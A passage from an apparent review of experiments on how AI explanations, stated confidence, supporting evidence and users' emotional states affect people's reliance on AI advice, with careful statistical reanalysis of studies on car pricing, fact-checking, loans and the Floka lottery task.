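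By 2020 several teams had reported that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually better at the task than the participants, so anything that made people defer to it would raise their scores. They therefore chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test. People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

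A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues had similar results. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw only the predictions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations had no detectable effect on this gap.

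An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they improve some decisions and worsen others, as one would expect if they both make advice easier to check and make the AI seem more competent. To tell which, experimenters have to count decisions with right and wrong advice separately, as in the example of a hundred decisions, and more recent experimenters have mostly done so.

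### Trust and responsibility in car pricing

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure opposing effects of the same explanation. In March 2025, the researchers asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer, but they got no feedback on their accuracy. For 102 of them, the prediction came with a feature-importance chart made with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The other 98 saw only the prediction.

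The model was about 98% accurate, which would have left almost no errors to catch. The researchers therefore tampered with the data for some cars until the model was wrong half the time, and chose errors they thought people could spot.

They counted helpful switches, from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, and harmful switches, from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one. The average participant made 0.60 helpful switches and 1.00 harmful ones, so consulting the AI lowered the number of correct answers by about 0.4 per person on average. More than half the participants made no harmful switches. These are counts rather than rates, and someone who starts with mostly right answers has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, so the gap doesn't prove that people are more easily led into error than out of it.

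Afterwards, participants rated how clearly the AI had shown its reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a single model that estimated several relationships at once.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Receiving explanations → perceived transparency | 0.192 |
| Perceived transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 |
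| Perceived transparency → responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 |
| Trust in competence → harmful switches | 0.265 |
| Responsibility placed on the AI → harmful switches | 0.327 |
| Perceived transparency → harmful switches, with trust and responsibility held constant | −0.255 |

Multiplying the links along each route gives its size. The route through trust is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211, and the route through responsibility is 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. They total 0.428 in the harmful direction. The direct link offsets 0.255 of this, leaving 0.173. On this account, seeing how the AI works protects people from its errors, but it also makes them trust the AI and hand it responsibility, and the combined harm from these two is larger than the protection.

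The evidence for this account is weaker than the large coefficients make it appear. The experiment randomized only whether explanations were present. Their presence correlated at 0.105 with harmful switches, about 0.3 extra switches per 12 cars, and with 200 people a correlation that small could easily be chance. Its correlations with trust (0.097) and responsibility (0.100) were no stronger. The large coefficients are between questionnaire answers, and people who like a system tend to rate it highly on everything. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so someone who had followed the AI all along might have called it competent to make sense of having done so.

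The protective link needs particular caution. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.139). The relationship becomes negative only when the model compares people who report equal trust and responsibility, so it describes people who find the AI more transparent without trusting it more. Such people probably exist, and designers hope for users like them, but transparency and trust correlated at 0.774, so the sample can't have contained many. The link was also only just significant (p = 0.045).

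In the study by Matschak and colleagues, people who saw the AI as transparent made more helpful switches and more harmful ones, with almost identical total effects (0.174 and 0.173). The researchers conclude that transparency encourages harmful switches more readily, because none of the separate links to helpful switches was significant. But the similar total effects fit Bansal's finding better than they fit a particular susceptibility to bad advice.

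### Following more without discriminating better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) also tested people on used cars, but varied two things that the AI disclosed. The 240 participants, in four groups of 60, each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings from a German website were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, had assessed each car three times, from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some participants also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

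They define appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. This share rose from 61.8% in the plainest version to 66.9% in the fullest. The last column of the table below applies the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues to a user who follows the same share of the advice regardless of its quality.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions | Expected with no discrimination |
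|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 59.5% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 62.1% |

Correct decisions rose by 5.1 percentage points from the first row to the last. A user who followed the AI equally often, but couldn't tell its right advice from its wrong advice, would have gained 4.6 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. Someone who ignored the cars and always agreed with the AI would have been correct 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

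The same shift would have helped little with a less accurate AI. If the AI had been right only half the time, as in the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, and people had followed and rejected its advice at the same rates, they would have made 55.8% of decisions correctly with the plainest version and 56.4% with the fullest. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, people would have made fewer correct decisions with the fullest version than with the plainest.

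Explanations did somewhat better than separate verdicts. Across both versions of the display, they raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These results do not establish that explanations help with right advice and do no harm with wrong advice, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts, which makes harm hard to detect, and the researchers found no sign that explanations affected responses to the two kinds of advice differently. The overall benefit of explanations, 2.9 points, was significant on the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance and borderline on a two-sided one.

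The separate verdicts help show the effect of apparent competence, because the researchers arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its photo-based and detail-based verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but participants treated it as confirmation. Displaying verdicts that agreed raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate at which they caught wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Displaying verdicts that conflicted had no effect.

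Both opinions came from one model, so whatever made it misjudge a car from the photographs could also make it misjudge the same car from the details. A buyer would have better reason to feel reassured if two mechanics agreed. An explanation that lists several reasons may reassure people in a similar way if they treat each reason as independent evidence.

### Stated confidence, counterfactuals and love of thinking

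Real systems often show users the AI's confidence alongside its explanations. Cau and Spano compared confidence and explanations in a study of 288 people, who each decided on eight loan applications. One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: similar past applicants, a chart of feature importance, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

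Confidence had by far the clearest effect. High confidence multiplied the odds that people would agree with the AI by about 3.4, and they found those decisions easier. But a confidence score will only improve people's decisions if it tracks accuracy, and in this set of loans it didn't. The AI was right on two of the four loans where it was highly confident and on three of the four where it was less confident. Participants had some chance to notice this, because they first judged eight practice loans with the same mix and saw the right answer after each one. But eight cases are few to learn from, and participants got no feedback on the loans that counted.

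The explanations had much less effect. Cau and Spano had predicted that feature charts would produce the most accurate decisions, but they didn't. In the abstract, they write that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but that result (p = 0.0149) missed their threshold of 0.01, which they had set to allow for testing several hypotheses, and direct comparisons between the groups found no differences.

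The accuracy coefficients in Cau and Spano's follow-up analysis suggest that counterfactual explanations helped people mainly when the AI was wrong, although Cau and Spano conclude that the explanations encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right. If wrong advice is the baseline, as it normally would be in such a model, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. That would mean counterfactuals helped people tell good advice from bad, plausibly because they made the advice easy to check. For example, it is easy to see the mistake in a statement that the AI would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned slightly less. Participants nevertheless rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature charts, which is a reason not to choose explanations by how much people like them.

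This is weak evidence because the AI was wrong on three loans, and every participant saw the same three. A counterfactual that happened to be revealing for one applicant could produce the whole effect.

*Need for cognition* is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the loan study, people who scored high on it were no more accurate than the others, even though they would be expected to get more from an explanation. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last.

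The same researchers then combined part of this data with an experiment on hiring, 242 people in all. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compares feature charts for the individual case with rules or summaries of how the model works in general. When the AI was right, charts multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46. But with only two options, a correct decision in those cases was simply agreement with the AI, so the increase could as easily come from the AI seeming more competent as from people judging better.

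When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect seemed to depend on personality. Charts cut the copying of wrong answers from roughly 28% to 11% among people who don't much enjoy thinking, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among those who do. People who enjoy thinking may have put their effort into justifying the AI's answer. The result may also be due to chance, because it rests on 133 decisions and only just reached significance (p = 0.041). The copying rates are uncertain too. For hiring decisions, the paper's own coefficients imply that people who don't much enjoy thinking copied 81% of wrong answers with a summary and 62% with a chart. The finding should be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

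### Reasons and evidence

In all these experiments, the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. Someone who wants to know whether the answer is true may instead need evidence about the case. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people both this evidence and explanations of the AI's reasoning.

The 208 participants checked eight factual claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. Everyone could open two documents that the model had based its answer on, without leaving the page. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide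 whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The explanations made no significant difference to reliance on right or wrong advice. Participants did well at telling the two apart, and were about 37 points more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. In the car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the difference was about 12 points with the plainest display and 13 with the fullest. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and "do more research" is an easier way to withhold agreement than declaring the AI wrong. But the documents gave people a way to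 check the answer, and a buyer looking at photographs of a car had nothing comparable.

Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In an earlier experiment that supplied links to outside sources, people clicked on one or more of them only 22% to 28% of the time. When the evidence is on the same page, readers can check it with one click and no searching.

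Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Of the people given no real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment. It might do harm if the explanation were a misleading summary, because the people most inclined to trust the AI also used its explanations more and the evidence less.

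The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every participant had them and there was no comparison group with explanations alone. Warren and colleagues also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, which spared them the hardest part of checking a claim online. Even so, several people tried to guess where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

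The correlation of 0.425 given earlier for this experiment needs a correction. It is reprinted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and is between participants' trust in the AI and how often they used its verdict. Within the three groups, however, the reported correlations between trust and agreement with the AI were all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Because the groups barely differed in trust or agreement, the four correlations can't all be right.

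### When the explanation itself is wrong

A wrong explanation can help or hurt, depending on whether the reader notices the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had participants answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal had found. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on the wrong answers, and listing sources had a similar effect. Contradictions are among the easiest errors to detect, because the reader needs no knowledge of the subject, only enough attention to compare two sentences.

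Participants in the fact-checking experiment described doing the same. One wrote that they could "spot errors in the AI's logic" by reading its explanations. Comparing an explanation with the documents showed whether the model had interpreted them correctly.

Wrong explanations do harm when the reader doesn't notice the error. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer et al., 2025) studied 160 people, focusing on cases where the AI's advice was right but its explanation was wrong. These explanations made people and AI perform worse together. Participants also picked up the faulty reasoning and used it later when they worked alone. A measure of reliance would miss this harm because it counts following right advice as appropriate, even when the person follows it for a bad reason.

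Too much explanation can also make a model's errors harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, probably because they were following the calculation and paid less attention to the apartment.

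### Conditions for help and harm

Separating the results by condition removes some of the apparent disagreement between them. The evidence is good for some conditions, but for others it comes from only one experiment or from questionnaire answers.

| Condition | Effect of the explanation | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the reasons is much easier than solving the problem, and the check exposes errors | People reject more wrong advice | Fairly firm for mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the cost directly; few practical explanations meet the condition |
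| The reasons describe the AI's workings and give no new way to test the answer | Discrimination doesn't improve, and people often follow right and wrong advice more | Firm on discrimination; less so on following, since explanations did not raise it for Warren and colleagues |
| The AI is more accurate than the user | Scores rise if people follow it more | Firm, and mostly arithmetic |
| The AI is no more accurate than the user | Following it more brings no gain, or a loss | Firm as arithmetic; the direct effect of explanations in the car-pricing experiment was too small to be sure of |
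| The display contains signs of agreement or confidence that don't track accuracy | People follow wrong advice more | Fairly firm, from experiments that varied the signs themselves |
| The explanation contradicts itself | People rely less on wrong answers | Tentative: one experiment, plus participants' own accounts |
| Right advice comes with wrong reasons | Joint performance falls, and people learn the wrong reasons | Tentative: one experiment |
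| Evidence about the case is one click away | People may discriminate well with or without an explanation | Promising, but nobody in the fact-checking experiment went without the evidence |
| The explanation leads users to hold the AI responsible | People adopt more wrong advice | Weak: the link is between survey answers and behaviour |
| The user enjoys effortful thinking | Unclear | Very weak, and the analyses disagree |

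Shared responsibility is the easiest of the weak entries to test properly. An experimenter could tell half the participants that they will have to defend their decisions to someone afterwards, and see whether explanations still make that half copy wrong advice more often.

Emotional load could change every term in the decision to check. Fear of a real loss raises *L*, but it may also raise *C* and lower *d* if worry takes up the attention that checking needs. We can't tell from experiments on calm people which effect is stronger.

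## Studies that measure arousal during lottery decisions

Researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld in Germany have studied explained advice and users' emotional states together. Participants chose between gambles, received a recommendation from an on-screen agent called Floka, and could then change their choice. In 2024 the group reported that the same explanation affected aroused and calm people differently. The task comes from experimental economics, and it largely determines how much readers can conclude about good decisions from this result.

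### Ten pairs of gambles

Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the task in 2002 to measure how much risk a person will take. Participants choose one gamble from each of ten pairs. Option A is fairly safe because it pays either $2.00 or $1.60. Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first pair, both options have a 10% chance of paying the higher amount. The chance rises by 10 percentage points with each pair, so the higher amount is certain in the tenth.

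In the fourth pair, the average payoffs are

A: 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76

B: 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60

so A is worth 16 cents more. In the fifth pair B overtakes it, at about $1.98 against $1.80. Someone who cares only about average winnings will therefore choose A four times and switch to B at the fifth pair. Most people in Holt and Laury's experiment stayed with A for longer, which costs a little money on average but makes the payoff more predictable. A very cautious person might wait until the ninth pair, and that isn't a mistake either. Only the tenth pair has a wrong answer, because A then pays $2.00 for certain and B pays $3.85 for certain.

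Lammert, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in XAI*, simplified the task for 742 people recruited online. They drew the gambles as urns of coloured balls and asked participants to mark the one point where they would switch from gamble A to gamble B. This replaced ten choices with a single number from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more caution. One random draw then picked a pair and another decided the payoff, which was between €0.10 and €3.85. The choice of switch point had little effect on expected earnings. At the original payoffs, moving it from the eighth pair to the sixth gains about 14 cents on average.

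Before the lottery, participants answered eleven questions from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, about topics such as their health and willingness to take risks at work. An answer above the panel's median added or subtracted one point, and the total gave the switching point that the researchers treated as best for that person. Participants also rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions. They then chose a switching point alone, saw Floka's recommendation, and chose again.

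Floka is a robot head with an adult face but large round eyes and a small nose, which tend to make faces look trustworthy. The paper describes Floka's advice as coming from an AI system, though the calculation is addition simple enough to do by hand.

### Five versions of the advice

Every participant read a recommendation such as "You should switch at lottery 6 to the right side", meaning to choose B from the sixth pair onwards. The rest of the message depended on which of five groups they were in.

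| Condition | What followed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "I have calculated from your personality profile that this matches your risk type." |
| Transparent | A table of all the questionnaire answers behind the score, with the effect of each |
| Guided | The sentence about the personality profile, then three reasons, such as "you tend to take fewer risks at work" |
| Emotional | A description of the user's mood, then "Your emotions can lead to a biased assessment of your risk" and a suggestion to reconsider |
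| Authoritarian | "Another decision is not appropriate!" |

The "no explanation" message gives a reason of sorts, since it tells users that Floka fitted the advice to them. The guided message repeats that claim and adds three reasons, so comparing the two isolates the effect of those three reasons. The emotional and authoritarian messages omit the claim, so if they do worse than "no explanation", the omission may explain why.

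According to the 2024 paper, the researchers also selected the features in the guided explanation at random, so it was not a summary of the main ones. Each answer counted for one point, so no answer was more important than another. Lammert's doctoral dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI* (2025), however, renames the explanation "cognitive" and says that it showed the three most important features.

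The researchers chose the direction of the reasons. The first two favoured taking risks when the recommended switch was early and caution when it was late, and users with a recommendation in the middle got one of each. The direction of the third reason depended on the gap between the user's first choice and the advice. A user whose answers mostly fitted the recommendation might therefore never see the answers that counted against it, whereas the transparent table showed everything. If people follow guided explanations more than transparent ones, it could be because they have less to read or because they see fewer reasons to disagree.

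### Who followed the advice

Lammert and colleagues counted someone as taking the advice if their second choice moved towards it, even if it moved only one step or went past the recommendation. They left out the 80 people who had already chosen the recommended point and stayed there. The table gives the results for the other 662, with distance measured in steps from the recommendation.

| Condition | Moved towards the advice | Average final distance, people who moved towards it | Average final distance, everyone else |
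|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 61.5% (83 of 135) | 0.88 | 2.56 |
| Emotional | 60.6% (80 of 132) | 1.09 | 2.73 |
| Transparent | 58.1% (68 of 117) | 1.24 | 3.33 |
| Authoritarian | 57.9% (81 of 140) | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| No explanation | 50.7% (70 of 138) | 0.66 | 2.91 |

The paper's main conclusion is that guided explanations produce more reliance than transparent ones. The share of people who took the advice gives almost no support for this, because a gap of 3.4 percentage points could easily be chance. The main support is that people with a guided explanation finished closer to the advice than those with a transparent one, both among people who took it (p = 0.095, significant only at the researchers' 10% threshold) and among people who rejected it (p = 0.015).

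The second result is hard to interpret. Most people who reject advice keep their first choice, so they end as far from the advice as they started. In the transparent group, only one person moved away from the recommendation. The result therefore mainly shows that people who rejected transparent advice had started further from it than people who rejected guided advice. Guided explanations may have persuaded more of the people who started far away, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

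A better comparison includes everyone, because the researchers randomly assigned people to explanations but not to accepting or rejecting the advice. Combining the two columns of distances gives averages of 1.53 steps for guided explanations, 1.77 for no explanation and 2.12 for transparent ones. Based on the published spreads, a gap as large as that between guided and transparent explanations would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but the design allows ten comparisons between groups. When the researchers adjusted for people's first choices and how far these were from the advice, none of the four explanations differed significantly from no explanation in final distance. The advantage of guided over transparent explanations is therefore plausible, but small and not firmly established.

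The comparison between guided explanations and no explanations is similarly borderline. The shares who took the advice differ by nearly 11 percentage points (p = 0.073). The paper prints a chi-square value of 1.42 for this test, but its counts give about 3.2, which fits the p-value. After adjusting for age, education, first choice and other factors, the difference is still about 11 points and significant only at the 10% level.

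The authoritarian message makes it doubtful that the reasons produced even this difference. It gave no reasons, yet 57.9% of people moved towards the advice after reading it, a slightly smaller share than in the guided group. Across all four versions with an added message, 59.5% moved, compared with 50.7% for "no explanation". Any firm or personal remark from Floka may have encouraged a few more people to move.

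### Trust and sorting

The group given no explanation had the smallest share of people who took Floka's advice, but those who did take it reported more trust in it than people who took it in the guided, emotional and authoritarian groups. People in the no-explanation group who rejected the advice also reported more trust than those who rejected guided, transparent or authoritarian advice. Lammert and colleagues conclude that an explanation can raise reliance without raising trust.

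The explanations could produce part of this pattern by changing who follows the advice. Suppose six users rate their trust at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the three most trusting follow the advice. Followers then average 5 and rejecters average 2. If a more persuasive message also persuades the user who rated it 3, the averages fall to 4.5 and 1.5, although nobody's trust has changed. This sorting did not affect the 80 people who had chosen the recommended point from the start, and their trust did not differ significantly between conditions. With about 16 people per condition, however, only a large difference could have been detected.

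Across the whole experiment, people who took the advice still trusted it more than those who rejected it, with average ratings of 4.41 and 3.32 out of 7. As in the car-pricing experiment, though, participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect those decisions.

### Aroused and calm participants

Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024), in *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, asked whether the best explanation depends on the user's emotional state. They ran a similar experiment with the same five conditions, but split participants at the median of arousal into a highly aroused half and a calm half, and split them by valence in the same way. According to *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), these were incidental emotions, which people had before the task and which were unrelated to it.

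| | Aroused participants | Calm participants |
|---|---|---|
| Guided explanation | More reliance than with no explanation | Less reliance than with no explanation |
| Emotional explanation | More reliance than with no explanation | No clear difference reported |

Valence showed no consistent pattern. Lammert reports that the difference between aroused and calm people was itself statistically significant for both guided and emotional explanations, after adjusting for other variables. Some of the earlier experiments on anxiety and human advice narrowly missed significance on this kind of test.

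If the result is right, an average over all users could be misleading. For example, if a guided explanation raises the weight of advice by 0.15 among aroused people and lowers it by 0.10 among calm people, the average effect across equal numbers of each is 0.025. A researcher who hadn't measured arousal would probably conclude that explanations make no difference. Opposite effects like these could explain some of the near-zero averages in experiments whose participants were assumed to be calm.

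The finding for guided explanations fits the idea that arousal narrows attention, so people can use three reasons but not a long table. Narrow attention can't fully account for it, because the "no explanation" message was even shorter and aroused people relied on it less. The emotional explanation also raised their reliance without giving any reasons for the recommendation. Aroused people may have recognised the description and decided that their first choice was hasty. Or the message may have made them doubt themselves, and they would then follow bad advice more readily too.

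Calm people followed the advice more when it came without an explanation. This does not show that they preferred it that way, as some summaries of this research say, because each participant saw only one version and never chose between them. The trust ratings that Lammert and colleagues collected also show how far behaviour and opinion can diverge.

### What the median split can support

Thommes and colleagues assigned explanations at random but only measured arousal. They can therefore attribute differences between explanations within each arousal half to the explanations themselves. They can't attribute the difference between the halves to arousal, because interest in the task could also produce it. Interested people may report more arousal and also read the reasons more closely, while bored people may skim the message and accept a bare recommendation because it is quick. Making a bored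 person anxious wouldn't necessarily change how they used an explanation. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers measured.

Dividing people at the median also discards information. It treats someone just above the median the same as the most agitated person in the sample, but differently from someone just below it. When a bell-shaped measure has a straight-line relationship with behaviour, a median split shrinks the correlation by about a fifth and reduces statistical power about as much as discarding a third of the participants. If the relationship is curved, the split can hide its shape altogether. This matters here because members of the same group later reported a U-shaped relationship, with less reliance at moderate arousal than at either extreme. Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* describes that research.

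A median split also labels half of any sample "highly aroused", however calm everyone is. Lammert describes the setting of both experiments as emotionally neutral, so the "highly aroused" participants were only the more aroused half of a group doing a small paid task. They probably felt little like the terrified man waiting to hear about his lung. Her later experiment, which deliberately made people angry, is better evidence about strong emotion.

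The two 2024 papers may not be independent either. They have five authors in common and use the same task, agent and explanations. Lammert describes both papers but does not say whether they share participants. The second paper includes an anxiety questionnaire that *Humans in XAI* doesn't mention, so it may have used a new sample, or the first paper may have just left the questionnaire out. Until that is clear, the second paper shouldn't count as a separate replication of the first.

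The papers also measure reliance differently. Thommes and colleagues used weight of advice, which Lammert and colleagues had avoided because they thought it handled movement away from the advice badly. It is also coarse on a ten-point scale. Without overshooting or moving away, a person who starts one step from the recommendation can score only 0 or 1, while a person who starts five steps away has six possible scores.

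### A lottery with no correct answer

Even a perfect measure of reliance would not show whether people were right to rely on Floka. Switching at the fifth pair earns the most money on average, but a cautious person can sensibly switch at the eighth. Without an independent standard for each person, nobody can say which recommendations were correct, so overreliance, underreliance and discrimination can't be measured. Lammert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly address overreliance and underreliance. If a guided explanation makes aroused people follow Floka more, it may improve their choices or lead them to abandon good ones.

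They reply that each person does have a best answer. They argue that people's attitudes to risk are fairly stable, but that emotion or a confusing task can pull a particular choice away from those attitudes. Someone who usually enjoys a gamble, for example, may choose too cautiously after a frightening morning. If so, advice based on the person's lasting preferences would correct the distortion, and following it more closely would improve the choice. This is a reasonable aim for an adviser, and it suits decisions like the biopsy, where the right answer depends partly on how much risk the patient can accept.

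But the argument holds only if the questionnaire measures those lasting preferences better than the lottery choice does. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people 39 different measures of risk taking. Questionnaire answers were fairly stable over six months, which supports the argument. Choices in games such as lotteries were much less stable and only weakly related to the questionnaire answers. A questionnaire can therefore be a good measure of how someone approaches risk in life but a poor guide to where they should switch between gambles worth a few euros.

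To convert the score into a switching point, the researchers assumed that each point on the questionnaire equals one step in the lottery. But answering one more question above the national median does not imply that a person should switch exactly one pair earlier. Only 80 of the 742 participants (11%) chose the recommended point first and kept it, and someone who marked one of the ten points at random would match the recommendation 10% of the time. A useful questionnaire could often miss an exact match by a step or two. The researchers interpret a gap between the first choice and the score as a sign that the person chose badly, but it could equally be an error in the score.

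The reply also assumes that emotion affects the lottery choice but not the questionnaire. Participants completed both in one sitting, so they answered questions about their health and willingness to take risks in the same mood. An anxious person might describe himself as more cautious than he normally is. Floka would then recommend a cautious choice, and the explanation would present his anxiety as part of his personality.

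Researchers could test the reply by asking people about risk on several calm days before the experiment and checking whether the score predicts their repeated choices without advice. They could then give some participants advice that matches the score and others advice deliberately set four steps away from it. If guided explanations help aroused people choose well, they should follow the matching advice more and the mismatched advice no more than before. If they follow both more, the explanation has only made them easier to persuade.

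## Experiments that induce fear, happiness, anger or arousal

In the lottery studies, aroused people responded to Floka's explanations differently from calm people, but they may also have been more interested in the task. Researchers can rule out interest as the cause by randomly choosing which participants to make anxious and which to make happy. Both groups will then contain roughly equal shares of interested people, cautious people and people who like robots, so a clear difference in how the groups then behave must come from what the experimenter did to them.

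A change in how much people rely on AI advice after an emotion is induced may have a cause other than the emotion. Someone who has spent five minutes writing about a car crash is probably more anxious than before, but they may also be tired of writing, and less sure of their own judgement if they were the driver.

### What an experiment has to vary

Randomly induced anxiety can show whether anxiety changes how far people follow advice. To find out whether it changes the effect of an explanation, a researcher needs four groups: anxious people with and without an explanation, and calm people with and without one. The result of interest is a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an *interaction*:

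(anxious with explanation − anxious without) − (calm with explanation − calm without)

Suppose anxious people give advice a weight of 0.60 with an explanation and 0.40 without, while calm people give it 0.45 and 0.35. The explanation adds 0.20 for anxious people and 0.10 for calm people, so anxiety increases the explanation's effect by 0.10. A researcher who tested only anxious people might credit the whole 0.20 to their anxiety, although half of it would also appear in calm people. If everyone received an explanation, the researcher would find a gap of 0.15 between anxious and calm people but wouldn't know that a third of it exists without explanations.

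Detecting an interaction also takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large average effect of the explanation, because the margin of error for the interaction is twice as large with the same participants. To study appropriate reliance, the researcher must also give all four groups both correct and incorrect advice. None of the experiments below meets all of these requirements.

### Inducing a feeling and checking that it arose

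Several of these experiments use *autobiographical recall*, in which people spend five to twelve minutes remembering, and often writing about, an event that made them feel a particular emotion. The method needs no equipment, and the memory matters to the person, whereas a film about a stranger may not. But everyone remembers a different event, and few bad memories involve only one feeling. In 2014 Caitlin Mills and Sidney D'Mello found that people who wrote about an event that had angered them also became sadder and more disgusted than people who wrote about a frightening one. If an angry group then ignores advice, sadness or disgust may be part of the reason.

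An unsolvable puzzle frustrates people immediately and doesn't depend on their willingness to relive something unpleasant, but it also makes them fail. In the disputed 2012 experiments on anxiety and human advice, low self-confidence predicted how much advice people took. Someone who has just failed at a puzzle might therefore follow an AI system's advice because they doubt themselves, regardless of their heart rate.

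Researchers usually check an induction by asking people to rate their feelings before and after it. In *Age, anger, and gratitude*, an online experiment, Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026) randomly assigned 132 young, middle-aged and older adults to recall something that had made them angry or grateful, or something neutral, and then gave them a judge–advisor task. The induction failed. The ratings showed that the three emotion groups didn't feel different enough to test whether anger and gratitude affect advice taking. Without the ratings, the groups' similar reliance on advice would have looked like evidence that these emotions make no difference, which would contradict de Hooge and colleagues.

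Participants' ratings of their own emotions can also mislead because a person who has just written about a terrifying night can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Heart rate is harder to fake, so it is worth measuring as well.

All of these methods produce incidental emotion, meaning emotion unrelated to the AI system's advice, and it is usually mild. No ethics committee would let researchers tell healthy volunteers that they might have cancer, so these experiments cannot reproduce the fear of a patient whose possible cancer is the subject of the advice.

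### Happy and anxious people choosing lotteries

Christian Schütze, Olesja Lammert and colleagues (2023) ran two laboratory experiments with the lottery task that the group later used online. In the first, they randomly assigned people to recall either a happy or an anxious experience for five minutes, then had them choose between gambles. Ratings before and after the recall showed that it produced the intended feelings.

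Appraisal theory predicts that anxious people will choose more cautiously than happy ones, but the experiment showed a trend in the opposite direction. Happy people may choose cautiously to protect their mood. In the 1980s the psychologist Alice Isen found that people in a good mood often avoided bets in which they could lose something real.

Lammert's dissertation treats the experiment as evidence that emotion biases decisions. The experiment may show that emotion affects decisions, though a trend is weak evidence even for this. But a bias is a departure from some better choice, and the experiment had only a happy group and an anxious one. Without a neutral group, we can't tell which emotion affected people's choices, or which group's choices were closer to what they would have been without the induced emotion.

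The direction of the effect matters for any system that tries to correct for emotion. If anxiety makes people too cautious, an adviser should nudge anxious users towards the riskier gamble, but if it makes them take too much risk, the same nudge would make their choices worse.

The second experiment added an adviser that participants believed was an AI system, but the researchers simulated it, a method known as *Wizard of Oz*. After the same five-minute recall, participants chose a gamble, received a recommendation with an explanation meant to counteract the influence of their emotions, and could then choose again. A smartwatch recorded their heart rate, and a webcam recorded their faces.

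Heart rate rose more in the anxious group than in the happy one, but the facial analysis software did not distinguish the groups. People turned their heads away from the camera and showed little expression. A system that used the webcam to decide who needed an explanation about emotion would have chosen almost at random.

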